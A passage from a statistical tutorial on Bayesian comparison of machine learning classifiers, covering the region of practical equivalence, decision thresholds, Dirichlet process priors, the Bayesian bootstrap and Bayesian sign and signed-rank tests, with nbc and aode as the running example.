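The probability that aode is better says nothing about whether the difference matters. For this purpose, Benavoli and colleagues use a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), an interval from −r to r of differences too small to matter. In classification they set r to 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy. The ROPE divides the posterior into three parts:

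- The area to the left of −0.01 is the probability that aode is practically better.
- The area between −0.01 and 0.01 is the probability that the two are practically equivalent.
- The area to the right of 0.01 is the probability that nbc is practically better.

*Time for a Change* swaps the outer two areas in one passage, assigning the left one to nbc, but it assigns them correctly when it discusses the individual data sets.

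On *anneal*, the edge of the ROPE at −0.01 lies 0.0094, or 1.71 times the scale, above the posterior mean. A Student distribution with 99 degrees of freedom has 95.4% of its area below that point. The other edge is 5.3 times the scale above the mean. The three probabilities are therefore 0.954 for aode, 0.046 for equivalence and practically zero for nbc.

The data set *squash-unstored* gives a much less certain result: 0.788 for aode, 0.086 for equivalence and 0.126 for nbc. These probabilities imply a posterior mean of about −5.6 points and a scale of about 5.7. The estimated lead of aode is almost three times as large as on *anneal*, but the uncertainty is ten times as large. (The probability that nbc is better at all is 0.165, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.33. The article's table of p-values has 0.304 for this data set, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

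The posterior on *squash-unstored* is so wide, with a scale of 5.7 points, that the ROPE would hold only 14% of it even if the mean were exactly zero. The low probability of equivalence there is therefore not evidence against equivalence. The ROPE can hold 95% of a posterior only if the scale is at most about half a point, which with 100 cross-validation results requires s to be below 1.45 points. Even on *anneal*, s is slightly above this limit, so the probability of equivalence would have been only 0.93 even if nbc and aode had tied on average.

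The result on *anneal* depends on two inputs that cannot be estimated from the scores, one of which is ρ. With ρ = 0.05 instead of 0.1, the probability that aode is practically better rises from 0.954 to 0.990, and with ρ = 0.2 it falls to 0.88. The data cannot correct a bad choice of ρ because, under the matching prior, averaging the likelihood over μ and σ removes ρ completely, so the posterior for ρ would equal its prior.

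The other input is the prior on μ. Suppose an analyst expects the difference to be around zero and gives this expectation the weight of one independent difference, k₀ = 1, while keeping a vague prior for σ. On *anneal* this is a weak prior, under which differences of 1.7 points in either direction are typical. It moves the posterior mean from −1.94 to −1.75 points and lowers the probability that aode is practically better to 0.92, which can reverse a decision that requires 0.95.

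### The 0.95 rule and the cost of errors

A researcher who compares many algorithms on many data sets may want to automate the decisions. Benavoli and colleagues suggest declaring aode practically better, nbc practically better or the two practically equivalent if the corresponding probability exceeds 0.95, and making no decision if none does. On *anneal*, the probability that aode is practically better only just exceeds 0.95, and on *squash-unstored* none of the three probabilities does. The rule gives a practical difference on 14 of the 54 data sets, practical equivalence on 7 and no decision on 33.

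They derive the threshold from a loss matrix, which assigns a cost to each decision in each possible situation:

| Decision | If aode is practically better | If they are equivalent | If nbc is practically better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare aode better | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Declare equivalence | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Declare nbc better | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| No decision | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The analyst multiplies each loss by the probability of the situation, adds up each row and chooses the decision with the lowest total. The expected loss of declaring aode better is 20 times the probability that this is wrong. On *anneal* it is 20 × 0.0455 = 0.91, slightly less than the loss of 1 for making no decision. On *squash-unstored* it is 20 × 0.212 = 4.24, so making no decision has the lower expected loss. In general, a declaration has a lower expected loss than making no decision when the probability that it is correct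 exceeds one minus the ratio of the two losses, here 1 − 1/20 = 0.95.

The 0.95 threshold is thus as conventional as the 5% level of a significance test, but the loss matrix at least makes the assumption behind it explicit. If the loss for an error were only ten times the loss for no decision, the threshold would be 0.90. Benavoli and colleagues allow thresholds of 0.90 or 0.80 where appropriate. *Squash-unstored* would remain undecided even at 0.80.

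The matrix also rests on assumptions that will not suit everybody. It assigns the same loss to declaring aode better when the two classifiers are equivalent as to declaring it better when nbc is ahead, though these are very different mistakes. The loss also doesn't depend on the size of the difference once it falls outside the ROPE. And an engineer who has to install one of the two classifiers cannot choose "no decision", the last row of the matrix. Without that row, declaring aode better has the lowest expected loss on *squash-unstored*, at 4.24 against more than 17 for either alternative. If the engineer's loss is the accuracy given up by choosing the worse classifier, only the sign of the posterior mean matters, and aode is the right choice on both data sets. The ROPE and the 0.95 rule are better suited to deciding what to claim in a publication.

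### Comparing an interval with the ROPE

The ROPE comes from psychology, where it is usually used with a different decision rule. Kruschke (2018), in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values*, compares the ROPE with the 95% highest density interval (HDI), which contains the most credible 95% of the posterior and is the central 95% when the posterior is bell-shaped. The analyst accepts the null value for practical purposes if the whole HDI lies inside the ROPE, and rejects it if the whole HDI lies outside. Otherwise, the analyst makes no decision.

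The two rules can lead to different conclusions from the same posterior, as they do for *anneal*. Its 95% HDI runs from −3.03 to −0.85 points, so it overlaps the ROPE by 0.15 points. Under Kruschke's rule there is no decision, while under the 0.95 rule aode is practically better. The central 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end, so it lies entirely to the left of the ROPE only if the probability on that side is at least 0.975.

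The two rules differ less when testing for equivalence. *How to choose between different Bayesian posterior indices for hypothesis testing* (2020) notes that if the HDI lies inside the ROPE, the ROPE must contain at least 95% of the posterior. The converse does not hold. On *hepatitis*, the HDI runs from −0.42 points to almost zero. A ROPE of ±0.4 points contains 96% of the posterior but not the whole HDI, so the algorithms count as equivalent only under the 0.95 rule. With a ROPE of one point, they count as equivalent under both rules.

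*Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) recommends reporting the probability of each hypothesis directly and accepting one when its probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.95. Benavoli and colleagues in effect use this rule. *The HDI + ROPE Decision Rule Is Logically Incoherent* objects to Kruschke's rule. A known problem with that rule is that an HDI depends on the scale of measurement. If the analyst expresses the same difference as a ratio of odds, for example, the 95% HDI may correspond to a different set of values, and the verdict may change even though the probabilities do not. Deciding by probabilities avoids this, provided that the analyst converts the limits of the ROPE along with the difference.

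The interval rule is not arbitrary, since it also follows from minimising expected loss under a suitable loss function. But "a 95% Bayesian test with a ROPE of 1%" describes both rules, so it is important to say which one produced a verdict.

### The width of the ROPE

Both rules depend on r. Benavoli and colleagues call one percentage point a sensible choice for classification and say that other domains may need another value, but they do not derive the one-point figure. Corani and colleagues call it a "sensible default" and argue for having some margin because, once a classifier is in use, the data may change over time or the training sample may turn out to be biased, and such effects can outweigh a small advantage measured in an experiment. This argument supports ignoring very small differences, but it does not show that the limit should be one point rather than half a point or two.

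Wainer tried to find the limit empirically. Swapping the two halves of each data set gave a margin of 1.12 points. The median gap between the error rate that cross-validation predicted and the error rate on new data was 1.34 points. As an independent check, he looked at the 50 leading entries in a competition to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The organisers had scored each entry on two test sets, and the median difference between the two scores was 0.68 points. He and Cawley later proposed a limit of about half a point.

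These proposals all lie between 0.5 and 1.34 points, which is close agreement as such things go. But the verdict on *anneal* changes within this range:

| r, in points | aode practically better | Equivalent | 0.95 rule | HDI rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.005 | aode better | aode better |
| 1.0 | 0.954 | 0.046 | aode better | no decision |
| 1.12 | 0.930 | 0.070 | no decision | no decision |
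| 1.34 | 0.861 | 0.139 | no decision | no decision |
| 2.0 | 0.457 | 0.543 | no decision | no decision |
| 3.0 | 0.029 | 0.971 | equivalent | no decision |
| 3.5 | 0.003 | 0.997 | equivalent | equivalent |

The probability that nbc is practically better is close to zero in every row. Under the 0.95 rule, aode wins if r is below 1.03 points, and the two classifiers are equivalent if r is above 2.85. The default of 1.0 is just inside the range where aode wins. An analyst who chose r after seeing the posterior could therefore obtain either verdict from the same scores. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) recommends fixing the margin in advance, using a standard from the field, such as the smallest difference that matters to patients in medicine. Where no standard exists, it recommends testing a range of widths.

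Kruschke gives similar advice in a passage that *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point ("Null") Hypothesis* quotes. If the HDI is far from the null value, or very narrow and right on top of it, any reasonable ROPE leads to the same conclusion. If the HDI is moderately narrow and close to the null value, the analyst can report how much of the posterior lies inside ROPEs of different widths. *Hepatitis* is an easy case, since even a margin of half a point gives equivalence, while *anneal* is a difficult one.

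*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of language model evaluations, tested nine comparisons at six ROPE widths. The HDI lay inside the ROPE for one comparison at ±0.005, three at ±0.01, five at ±0.02, eight at ±0.05, and all nine only at ±0.20. No comparison showed a practical difference at any width. Comparisons with little variation between test items reached equivalence first, so the order partly reflects how precise each estimate was.

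Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, questions whether any fixed number of points can be right. A gain of one point is probably unimportant for a classifier with 79% accuracy, but impressive for one with 98%, because it halves the errors. The running example has the same problem, because a ROPE of one point counts a one-point gain as equally negligible on every data set. On the first fold of *anneal*, nbc misclassifies 5.6% of the examples, so one point is almost a fifth of its errors. On the first fold of the data set *cmc*, it misclassifies 48.6%, so one point is only about a fiftieth of its errors.

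He also objects that researchers have not agreed on widths for most performance measures other than accuracy, such as the area under the ROC curve or the F1 score. A universal width would make no sense for a regression error in dollars, because its meaning would depend on what the dollars measure. These objections are strongest against using 0.01 as a default for everything. They have less force when a researcher knows the application and can judge how serious an additional error would be. The documentation for the software package baycomp, *Bayesian comparison of learning algorithms for dummies*, leaves the choice of width to the user on the grounds that the right width depends on the use case.

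### Margins scaled by effect size

Software can set the ROPE in standard deviations, so that nobody has to choose a number of points. Peña and Herbold (2025), in *SELU*, compared language models on software engineering tasks using Autorank, a package that automates such comparisons. They give the ROPE as ±0.1·d, where d is Cohen's effect size, and apply the 0.95 rule. Taken literally, this formula would give a wider ROPE to two models that are further apart. A more sensible version counts a difference as negligible if it is smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, half of what Cohen called a small effect. Across the tasks in SELU, the leading models' scores have standard deviations of about 13 points, so the margin would be about 1.3 points.

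A scaled margin works for any measure of performance and can be set without knowledge of the application, but it makes the meaning of "practically equivalent" depend on the noise in the experiment. A tenth of the standard deviation of the differences is 0.16 points on *anneal* and about 1.6 points on *squash-unstored*. The classifiers and the measure of performance are the same on both data sets. The margin is ten times wider on the second only because its results are noisier, and nothing about how the predictions are used makes a lost point ten times less important there.

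Wainer proposes a scaled margin for the narrower purpose of deciding whether one algorithm has won on a particular data set. To apply this "local ROPE", he divides the difference between the two mean scores by the average standard deviation of the algorithms' scores across folds, and counts a ratio below 0.4 as a tie. In his example, two gradient boosting programs reach accuracies of 52.5% and 52.4% on *cmc*, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 2.9 points over four folds. The ratio is about 0.04, so the programs tie.

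The limit of 0.4 comes from a calculation for a t-test with false positive and false negative rates of 30%. At this effect size, such a test needs about 30 measurements per algorithm. The calculation assumes independent measurements, which cross-validation does not provide, and the example has only four folds. A local ROPE may be a reasonable way to keep tiny leads from counting as wins, but a tie in this sense means only that the lead is small relative to the noise, and such a lead could still be useful in practice.

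For the correlated t-test on a single data set, scaling the ROPE to a tenth of s has a more serious drawback: under the 0.95 rule, two algorithms can never be judged equivalent. With 100 results from ten-fold cross-validation, the posterior scale τ is always 0.35 times s. The ROPE therefore extends only 0.29τ to either side of zero, and the probability inside it cannot exceed 0.23, even if the mean difference is exactly zero. More runs barely help, because τ never falls below a third of s. With 100 results, a judgment of equivalence would require a margin of at least 0.69 times s.

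## The Dirichlet process as a prior over unknown distributions

The argument for treating cross-validation results on one data set as normally distributed does not extend to the differences between data sets. In the running example, the 54 average differences (nbc's accuracy minus aode's) have a mean of −1.9 points and a standard deviation of 3.3. If they followed a normal curve, nbc would be ahead on 28% of data sets, or about 15 of the 54, but it was ahead on only 8. The lowest observed difference was −16.9 points, and under the same curve a difference that low has a probability of about three in a million. The few data sets on which nbc does very badly widen the curve, and because the curve is symmetric, it also widens on the side where nbc is ahead.

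An analyst could choose a curve with a longer left tail, but 54 values are too few to show which shape is right. A nonparametric analysis treats the distribution of differences as unknown, so its prior must be a distribution over distributions. Ferguson (1973), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*, wrote that Bayesians had had little success with such analyses because workable priors were hard to find. The prior should allow almost any distribution, and the posterior should be easy to calculate. These two aims tend to conflict, but Ferguson's Dirichlet process (DP) achieves both.

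### From the Beta to the Dirichlet distribution

The Beta distribution described φ, the probability of one of two outcomes. The Dirichlet distribution extends it to k outcomes, whose unknown probabilities y₁, …, yₖ add up to one. It has one positive parameter per outcome, and its density is proportional to

y₁^(a₁ − 1) · y₂^(a₂ − 1) · … · yₖ^(aₖ − 1).

If a is the sum of the parameters, then yⱼ has mean aⱼ/a and variance aⱼ(a − aⱼ)/(a²(a + 1)). The ratios of the parameters determine the expected probabilities, and a larger sum makes large deviations from those probabilities less likely.

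Suppose the three outcomes are a negative, a zero and a positive score difference, and the prior is Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), which treats all combinations of probabilities as equally credible. After one negative difference, the posterior is Dirichlet(2, 1, 1), and the expected probability of a negative difference rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Each further observation adds one to the parameter of its outcome. If the analyst merges two outcomes, their parameters are added together. Merging "zero" and "positive" in Dirichlet(2, 1, 1) gives Dirichlet(2, 2), which is the Beta(2, 2) distribution.

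### Definition of the Dirichlet process

Three outcomes record only the sign of a difference. Narrower bins would preserve more information about its size, but the analysis would then depend on where the analyst put their edges. The DP avoids this choice by covering all possible bins at once. It has two parameters, the base distribution G0 and the prior strength s. (In the t-tests, s was a standard deviation. From here on it is the prior strength.) A random distribution P follows a DP if, for every division of the possible differences into finitely many parts B₁, …, Bₖ,

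(P(B₁), …, P(Bₖ)) ~ Dirichlet(s·G0(B₁), …, s·G0(Bₖ)).

Here P(B) is the probability under the distribution P that a difference falls in B. The rule for merging outcomes keeps different divisions consistent, because merging two bins gives the same result as starting with the wider bin. Ferguson proved that this consistency is enough for such a random distribution to exist.

For a single set of differences A, P(A) follows a Beta distribution with mean G0(A) and variance

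G0(A)·(1 − G0(A)) / (s + 1).

G0 is therefore the distribution expected before seeing the data, and s controls how much P is likely to differ from it. For example, suppose G0 is continuous and symmetric around zero. The probability of a negative difference then has a prior mean of 1/2. Its prior standard deviation is 0.15 if s is 10 and 0.41 if s is 0.5.

A small s, such as 0.5, gives the probability of a negative difference a U-shaped prior rather than a flat one. With s = 0.5, 62% of the prior's area lies within 0.1 of zero or one. Under this prior, one of the two algorithms probably wins on nearly all data sets, and the two are equally likely to be the winner.

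If G0 covers the whole number line, the DP allows distributions of any shape, including skewed ones and ones with several peaks. But every P drawn from a DP is discrete, meaning that it places all its probability on separate points, even if G0 is continuous. Repeated values are therefore common. When G0 is continuous, the second difference exactly equals the first with probability 1/(s + 1), which is 2/3 for s = 0.5. Such frequent repeats are clearly unrealistic for accuracy differences on unrelated data sets.

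### The posterior

The posterior follows from the Dirichlet distribution's rule for adding observations. Take any division into bins. An observed difference z₁ falls into one of them and adds one to that bin's parameter. Adding a point of weight one at z₁ to the weighted base distribution s·G0 has the same effect, whichever bins the analyst chose. The posterior is therefore another DP. After n observed differences its strength is s + n, and its mean is

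s/(s + n) · G0 + n/(s + n) · (empirical distribution),

where the empirical distribution gives each observed difference a probability of 1/n. Ferguson interpreted the prior strength as faith in the prior guess, "measured in units of numbers of observations". With s = 0.5 and 54 data sets, G0 receives less than 1% of the weight. If G0 has a mean of zero, the estimated mean difference between nbc and aode moves only from −1.90 to −1.88 points.

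Under a Dirichlet process (DP) prior, the posterior mean converges to the true distribution, whatever its shape, as the number of independent observations grows. When Ferguson introduced the DP, he also used DP priors to derive the classical nonparametric sign test and Mann–Whitney statistic, a rank statistic for unpaired samples.

### Random weights on a pseudo-observation and the data

To calculate anything more complicated than a mean, an analyst can simulate distributions from the posterior. In *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test*, Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues (2014) write each simulated distribution as a weighted mixture. The observed differences z₁, …, zₙ receive weights w₁, …, wₙ, and the remaining weight w₀ goes to a new distribution drawn from the prior. The weights (w₀, w₁, …, wₙ) follow a Dirichlet(s, 1, …, 1) distribution.

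If G0 is continuous, a distribution drawn from the prior puts probability on infinitely many points. Analysts usually simulate it by stick-breaking. The analyst breaks a random piece off a stick of length one, assigns its length as a probability to a point drawn from G0, and repeats this with the rest of the stick. The breaking could go on forever, so the analyst stops when the remainder is very small.

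The simplest DP tests avoid this by placing the whole of G0 on a single pseudo-observation, z₀. Every piece of the stick then lands on the same point, and there is no need to break it. A draw from the posterior consists of just n + 1 points with random weights:

probability wᵢ on zᵢ for i = 0, 1, …, n, with (w₀, w₁, …, wₙ) ~ Dirichlet(s, 1, …, 1).

*A Bayesian Wilcoxon signed-rank test based on the Dirichlet process* (Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues, 2014) uses this form, which needs no sampling methods specific to the DP.

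This prior makes no sense as a literal belief, because under a DP based on the single point z₀, every difference is certain to equal z₀. The formula is still valid as a limit. If G0 is instead a narrow bell curve around z₀, every observation is possible, and as the curve narrows, the posterior for the same data approaches the one above. In effect, z₀ acts as the difference on an imaginary data set with weight s.

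The differences −2, −1, 4 and 5 from the signed-rank example illustrate this. Benavoli and colleagues use s = 0.5 and z₀ = 0 in their tutorial, a choice that needs justification. The Dirichlet parameters then add up to 4.5. We can simulate the weights by drawing an independent Gamma variable for each point, with the Dirichlet parameter as its shape, and dividing each variable by the total. The last two columns of the table show one draw, in which the Gamma values add up to 4.0.

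| Point | Dirichlet parameter | Expected weight | Gamma value | Weight in this draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (z₀) | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.222 | 0.6 | 0.150 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.222 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.222 | 0.4 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.222 | 1.4 | 0.350 |

In this draw, the probabilities of a negative, zero and positive difference are 0.525, 0.025 and 0.450. Averaged over all draws, the probabilities are 2/4.5 = 0.444, 0.5/4.5 = 0.111 and 2/4.5 = 0.444. The probability of a zero difference comes entirely from the pseudo-observation, because none of the four data sets produced a tie.

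These averages are predictions for a new data set. The probability that one algorithm is better overall is a different quantity, which depends on how the three probabilities vary from draw to draw. They vary a lot with only four data sets, and the probability of a negative difference has a standard deviation of 0.21.

### The Bayesian bootstrap and Rubin's objections

As s approaches zero, the pseudo-observation loses its weight and G0 no longer affects the posterior. The posterior then places Dirichlet(1, …, 1) weights on the observed differences alone. In the example, the expected probabilities become 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Ferguson described this limit as the "noninformative" Dirichlet prior, and in 1981 the statistician Donald Rubin introduced the resulting method as the Bayesian bootstrap.

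The Bayesian bootstrap is named after Bradley Efron's bootstrap, which draws n observations from the sample with replacement and recalculates the quantity of interest each time. An observation's weight in such a resample is always a multiple of 1/n. In a sample of four, each observation has a 32% chance of being left out. In the Bayesian bootstrap the weights vary continuously, but they have the same averages and their variances are n/(n + 1) times as large, so the two methods usually give similar results.

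For means, the Bayesian bootstrap also agrees closely with the t-test. Ferguson's variance formula gives the mean difference between nbc and aode a posterior standard deviation of 0.44 points, compared with a standard error of 0.45 in a t-test on the 54 averages. *A Large Sample Study of the Bayesian Bootstrap* (Lo, 1987) gives a theoretical justification for the bootstrap's intervals for means and variances in large samples.

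Rubin warned that both bootstraps rest on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions" and that nobody should use them without considering whether those assumptions are reasonable. Aitkin (2008), in *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference*, quotes two of Rubin's questions. One is whether it makes sense to assume that the sample contains every possible value. The other is whether nearby values should have similar probabilities, which the Bayesian bootstrap doesn't take into account.

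Because the Bayesian bootstrap assumes that no new values can occur, every draw in the example with four differences gives a difference above 5 a probability of zero, and the posterior contains no uncertainty about it. Rubin argued that the probability of a new value at least as large as the largest so far should be about 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest. This formula gives one in five for the example. For nbc and aode, it gives a probability of about 1.8% that nbc's lead on a new data set will exceed its previous maximum of 4.4 points.

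The limit is informative too. As s approaches zero, the probability that the first two differences are identical, 1/(s + 1), approaches one. The prior therefore puts almost all its probability on the difference being the same on every data set, with only its value unknown.

A pseudo-observation with positive weight at z₀ = 0 makes a difference of zero possible, but a difference above 5 still has probability zero. To avoid such gaps, the analyst needs either a spread-out G₀ or a set of priors, as in the imprecise Dirichlet process (IDP).

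### When discreteness matters

Ferguson gave an example in which discreteness causes a test to fail. The null hypothesis is that observations between 0 and 1 follow a uniform distribution, and the alternative is a DP with a uniform base distribution. Since repeated values are common under a DP and have probability zero under a uniform distribution, the best test rejects the null hypothesis only if two observations are equal. It would accept uniformity even if all the observations fell in a small part of the interval, as long as no two were the same.

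Discreteness matters much less when the question concerns a mean, a median or the probability of a broad range of values. Most questions about algorithms are like this: how often one algorithm wins, how often the difference lies inside the ROPE, or how large the difference is on average.

Aitkin tested the Bayesian bootstrap on means. He drew 1,000 samples of 40 families from a real population of 648 and used several methods to construct 95% intervals for the mean family income. The Bayesian bootstrap's intervals contained the true mean 92.7% of the time. The standard intervals, based on a normal distribution, were about 6% wider and contained it 94.5% of the time. Giving the unobserved incomes within the sample's range a total prior weight of one observation did not improve the Bayesian bootstrap's coverage, which was then 92.5%. After adjusting for width, Aitkin found no significant difference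 between the methods. The unrealistic prior therefore does little harm when estimating a mean from 40 observations, though its intervals are slightly too narrow. These results are less informative about comparisons on five or ten data sets.

Small collections of data sets can produce much worse errors. If aode beats nbc on all five data sets, the Bayesian bootstrap treats aode as certain to win on every future one. With s = 0.5 and z₀ = 0, the expected probabilities are 0.91 for a win by aode and 0.09 for a tie, but nbc's probability of winning is still exactly zero. A uniform prior on aode's probability of winning, with no ties, would give nbc a probability of 1/7, or about 0.14.

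The problem also affects questions about rare, large losses. If a new algorithm never did 20 points worse than the old one on 54 data sets, a posterior based on those data sets gives no useful estimate of how often such a loss might occur.

Rubin's point about neighbouring values matters at the edge of the ROPE. On the data set *german-credit*, the difference between nbc and aode is −1.014 points, which counts as a practical advantage for aode if the ROPE is 1.00 points but as equivalence if it is 1.02 points. Widening the ROPE by this much moves 1.8% of the expected probability from aode's advantage to equivalence. With five data sets, a single result near the edge would move almost a fifth of it.

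### Exchangeable data sets

All of these calculations treat the differences as independent draws from the same unknown distribution. The underlying idea is exchangeability. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) defines random quantities as exchangeable if permuting them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In a comparison of algorithms, this means that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect aode to lead by more on one named data set than on another.

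Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is exchangeable exactly when it behaves like independent draws with an unknown probability of "yes" that has a prior. The theorem extends to numerical outcomes, where the unknown quantity is a whole distribution. Anyone who considers an unlimited supply of data sets exchangeable is therefore committed to some prior over distributions, though not necessarily to a Dirichlet process.

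Closely related data sets violate this assumption. The 54 in the running example include three versions of *monks*, three of *solar-flare* and two of *squash*, and aode is ahead on all eight. Counting each family once leaves 49 data sets, and aode is ahead on 39 of them. With s = 0.5 and z₀ = 0, the expected share of data sets on which aode wins falls only from 0.81 to 0.79. In a smaller collection, a few near-duplicates could make the posterior far too narrow.

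A more serious difficulty is that future data sets may not belong to the same population as the ones in the benchmark. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of tables that contain text, explicitly makes the required assumption that its data sets are independent draws from one population. But researchers rarely have a list of all relevant data sets to sample from at random, and *Methodology of Algorithm Engineering* (2023) acknowledges that random sampling of real-world data is often not feasible. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) found that researchers studying algorithmic fairness often choose data sets because they are convenient or popular.

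When benchmarks are chosen this way, the posterior describes the data sets that the same selection habits would keep producing. Other users may face a different mix. Suppose that half of an engineer's tasks resemble the ten data sets on which nbc led or tied, and half resemble the other 44. Aode would then win on only half of the tasks. The posterior for aode's share of wins has a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so it gives a share of one half almost no probability. Ten times as many data sets chosen in the same way, with the same proportion of wins, would reduce the standard deviation to 0.02 but would not bring the estimate closer to the engineer's share of one half. The signed-rank test has the same weakness, because it also assumes independent draws from a common distribution.

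How much this matters in practice varies between fields. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), leaving out one of eight data sets raised one method's average accuracy by up to 3.66 points, and leaving out the three hardest raised it by up to 8.66 points. A difference between two methods may be more stable, since a hard data set lowers both scores. For optimisation algorithms, *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models* (2026) found that two collections of real-world problems differed substantially from the two standard academic collections, which also overlapped only weakly with each other.

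*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Rankings of algorithms on randomly generated prediction tasks largely carried over to clinically meaningful tasks, and from one source of patient data to another. The evidence across data sources is preliminary because there were only two. Even when rankings are similar, the distribution of differences between algorithms may not be, and the probability of practical equivalence depends on that distribution.

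Even the examples within a famous benchmark can fail to be exchangeable. *USPS* is a collection of 9,298 handwritten digits with a fixed split into training and test data. According to *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), any reasonable test decisively rejects the exchangeability of the digits in their original order. Random shuffling makes them exchangeable, and on the shuffled digits a method designed to err 5% of the time did so at about that rate. Shuffling a list of data sets, however, does not make it a random sample of the tasks that people will face.

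## The Bayesian sign and signed-rank tests

Two tests compare algorithms using draws from the DP posterior, which put random weights on the observed differences z₁, …, zₙ and the pseudo-observation z₀. The Bayesian sign test adds up the weights below, inside and above the ROPE separately. The Bayesian signed-rank test does the same for averages of pairs of differences, so a large difference can outweigh a small one. Benavoli and colleagues published the signed-rank version in 2014, and their 2017 tutorial added the ROPE.

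### The sign test

Let θ₋, θ₀ and θ₊ be the probabilities that the difference on a new data set lies below −r, between −r and r, or above r. In a single draw, θ₋ is the total weight of the points below −r, and the other two follow in the same way. Merging outcomes of a Dirichlet distribution adds their parameters together, so if z₀ lies inside the ROPE, the posterior is

(θ₋, θ₀, θ₊) ~ Dirichlet(n₋, n₀ + s, n₊),

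where n₋, n₀ and n₊ are the numbers of observed differences in the three regions. If z₀ lies elsewhere, s goes to the parameter of that region instead.

In the running example, z is nbc's accuracy minus aode's. With a ROPE of one percentage point, aode is practically better on 24 data sets and nbc on 3, and the other 27 differences lie inside the ROPE. The posterior with s = 0.5 and z₀ = 0 is Dirichlet(24, 27.5, 3).

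The test uses only these three counts, so Aode's lead of 1.01 points on *german-credit* has the same effect as its largest lead, 16.9 points.

### The signed-rank test

Wilcoxon's statistic counts the positive sums among all pairs of differences, including each difference paired with itself. The Bayesian test estimates how probable a positive sum is in the whole population of data sets. Let Z and Z′ be the differences on two data sets drawn independently from the unknown distribution P. The quantity of interest is

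θ = P(Z + Z′ > 0).

The sum is positive if both differences are positive, or if the positive one is larger in size than the negative one, so θ depends on the sizes of the differences as well as their signs. A value of θ above one half favours the algorithm whose score comes first in the subtraction, a value below one half favours the other, and one half favours neither.

In a draw from the posterior, θ is a sum over all pairs of points:

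θ = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ · wⱼ · H(zᵢ + zⱼ), with i and j running from 0 to n.

Here H is 1 for a positive sum, 0 for a negative sum and ½ for a sum of zero, which splits ties evenly between the two algorithms. A difference of zero paired with itself sums to zero, so it counts as a tie.

The draw in the previous section for the differences −2, −1, 4 and 5 shows the effect of using pairs. The two negative differences had a total weight of 0.525, the pseudo-observation at zero had 0.025, and the two positive differences had 0.450. The sum of a pair is positive whenever it includes 4 or 5, because both are larger in magnitude than either negative difference. The positive sums therefore have a total weight of 0.450² + 2 · 0.450 · 0.525 + 2 · 0.450 · 0.025 = 0.6975. Adding half the weight of the tie between z₀ and itself gives θ ≈ 0.698. This draw favours the first algorithm even though it makes a negative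 difference more probable than a positive one.

With a ROPE, the test compares the sums with −2r and 2r, because a sum below −2r means that the average of the two differences is below −r. There is no simple formula for the resulting posterior, so the analyst simulates it:

1. Calculate the n differences and add the pseudo-observation z₀ to the list.
2. For every pair of points, including each point with itself, record whether the sum is below −2r, between −2r and 2r, or above 2r.
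3. Draw a set of weights from the Dirichlet(s, 1, …, 1) distribution.
4. Multiply the two weights of every pair and add up the products in each of the three regions. The totals are one draw of θ₋, θ₀ and θ₊.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and record how often each of the three probabilities is the largest.

In the 2017 tutorial, Benavoli and colleagues used 150,000 draws, which took less than a second on a standard computer. The R function *bSignedRankTest*, from the scmamp package, makes only 1,000 by default. With 1,000 draws, a reported probability of 0.95 has a standard error of 0.007, so two runs on the same scores can fall on opposite sides of a 0.95 threshold.

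Software also differs in how it treats a sum of exactly 2r or −2r. The Python library baycomp splits its weight evenly between the two neighbouring regions, while the library verona counts it as equivalence, as the tutorial's formula does. In the running example, nbc's 2.000-point lead on *contact-lenses* and a tie on another data set produce such a sum, but the choice moves less than 0.1% of the expected probability. It could matter more for coarse scores, where many sums coincide.

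A more dangerous difference is the scale of the default ROPE, which is ±0.01 in scmamp and ±1 in verona. Someone who enters percentages into scmamp without changing the default gets a ROPE of ±0.01 percentage points.

### The link to Wilcoxon's statistic

In the Bayesian bootstrap, the limit as s approaches zero, the product wᵢwⱼ has an average of 1/(n(n + 1)) for two different points and 2/(n(n + 1)) for a point paired with itself. The double sum counts each pair of different points twice, so every pair ends up with the same average weight, 2/(n(n + 1)). The posterior mean of θ is therefore

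t / (n(n + 1)/2),

which is Wilcoxon's rank sum t divided by its largest possible value.

The supplement to the 2014 article, *The Bayesian Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, derives this from a formula that holds for any DP. Two draws from a random distribution with strength s + n are copies of the same draw with probability 1/(s + n + 1), and are otherwise independent draws from the posterior mean. For the four differences with s = 0, the chance of a copy is 1/5. Half of the copies and three quarters of the independent pairs have a positive sum. The mean probability of a positive sum is therefore 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.8 · 0.75 = 0.7, which matches Wilcoxon's t of 7 out of a possible 10.

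In this example, a sum is negative only if both differences are negative, so θ = 1 − B², where B is the total weight of −2 and −1 and has a Beta(2, 2) posterior distribution. θ exceeds one half when B is below √½, or 0.707, which happens with probability 3 · 0.707² − 2 · 0.707³ = 0.793. In the sign test, the positive differences have more than half the weight when B is below 0.5, which happens with probability 0.5. With two wins and two losses, the sign test favours neither algorithm, while the signed-rank test leans towards the first because its wins are larger.

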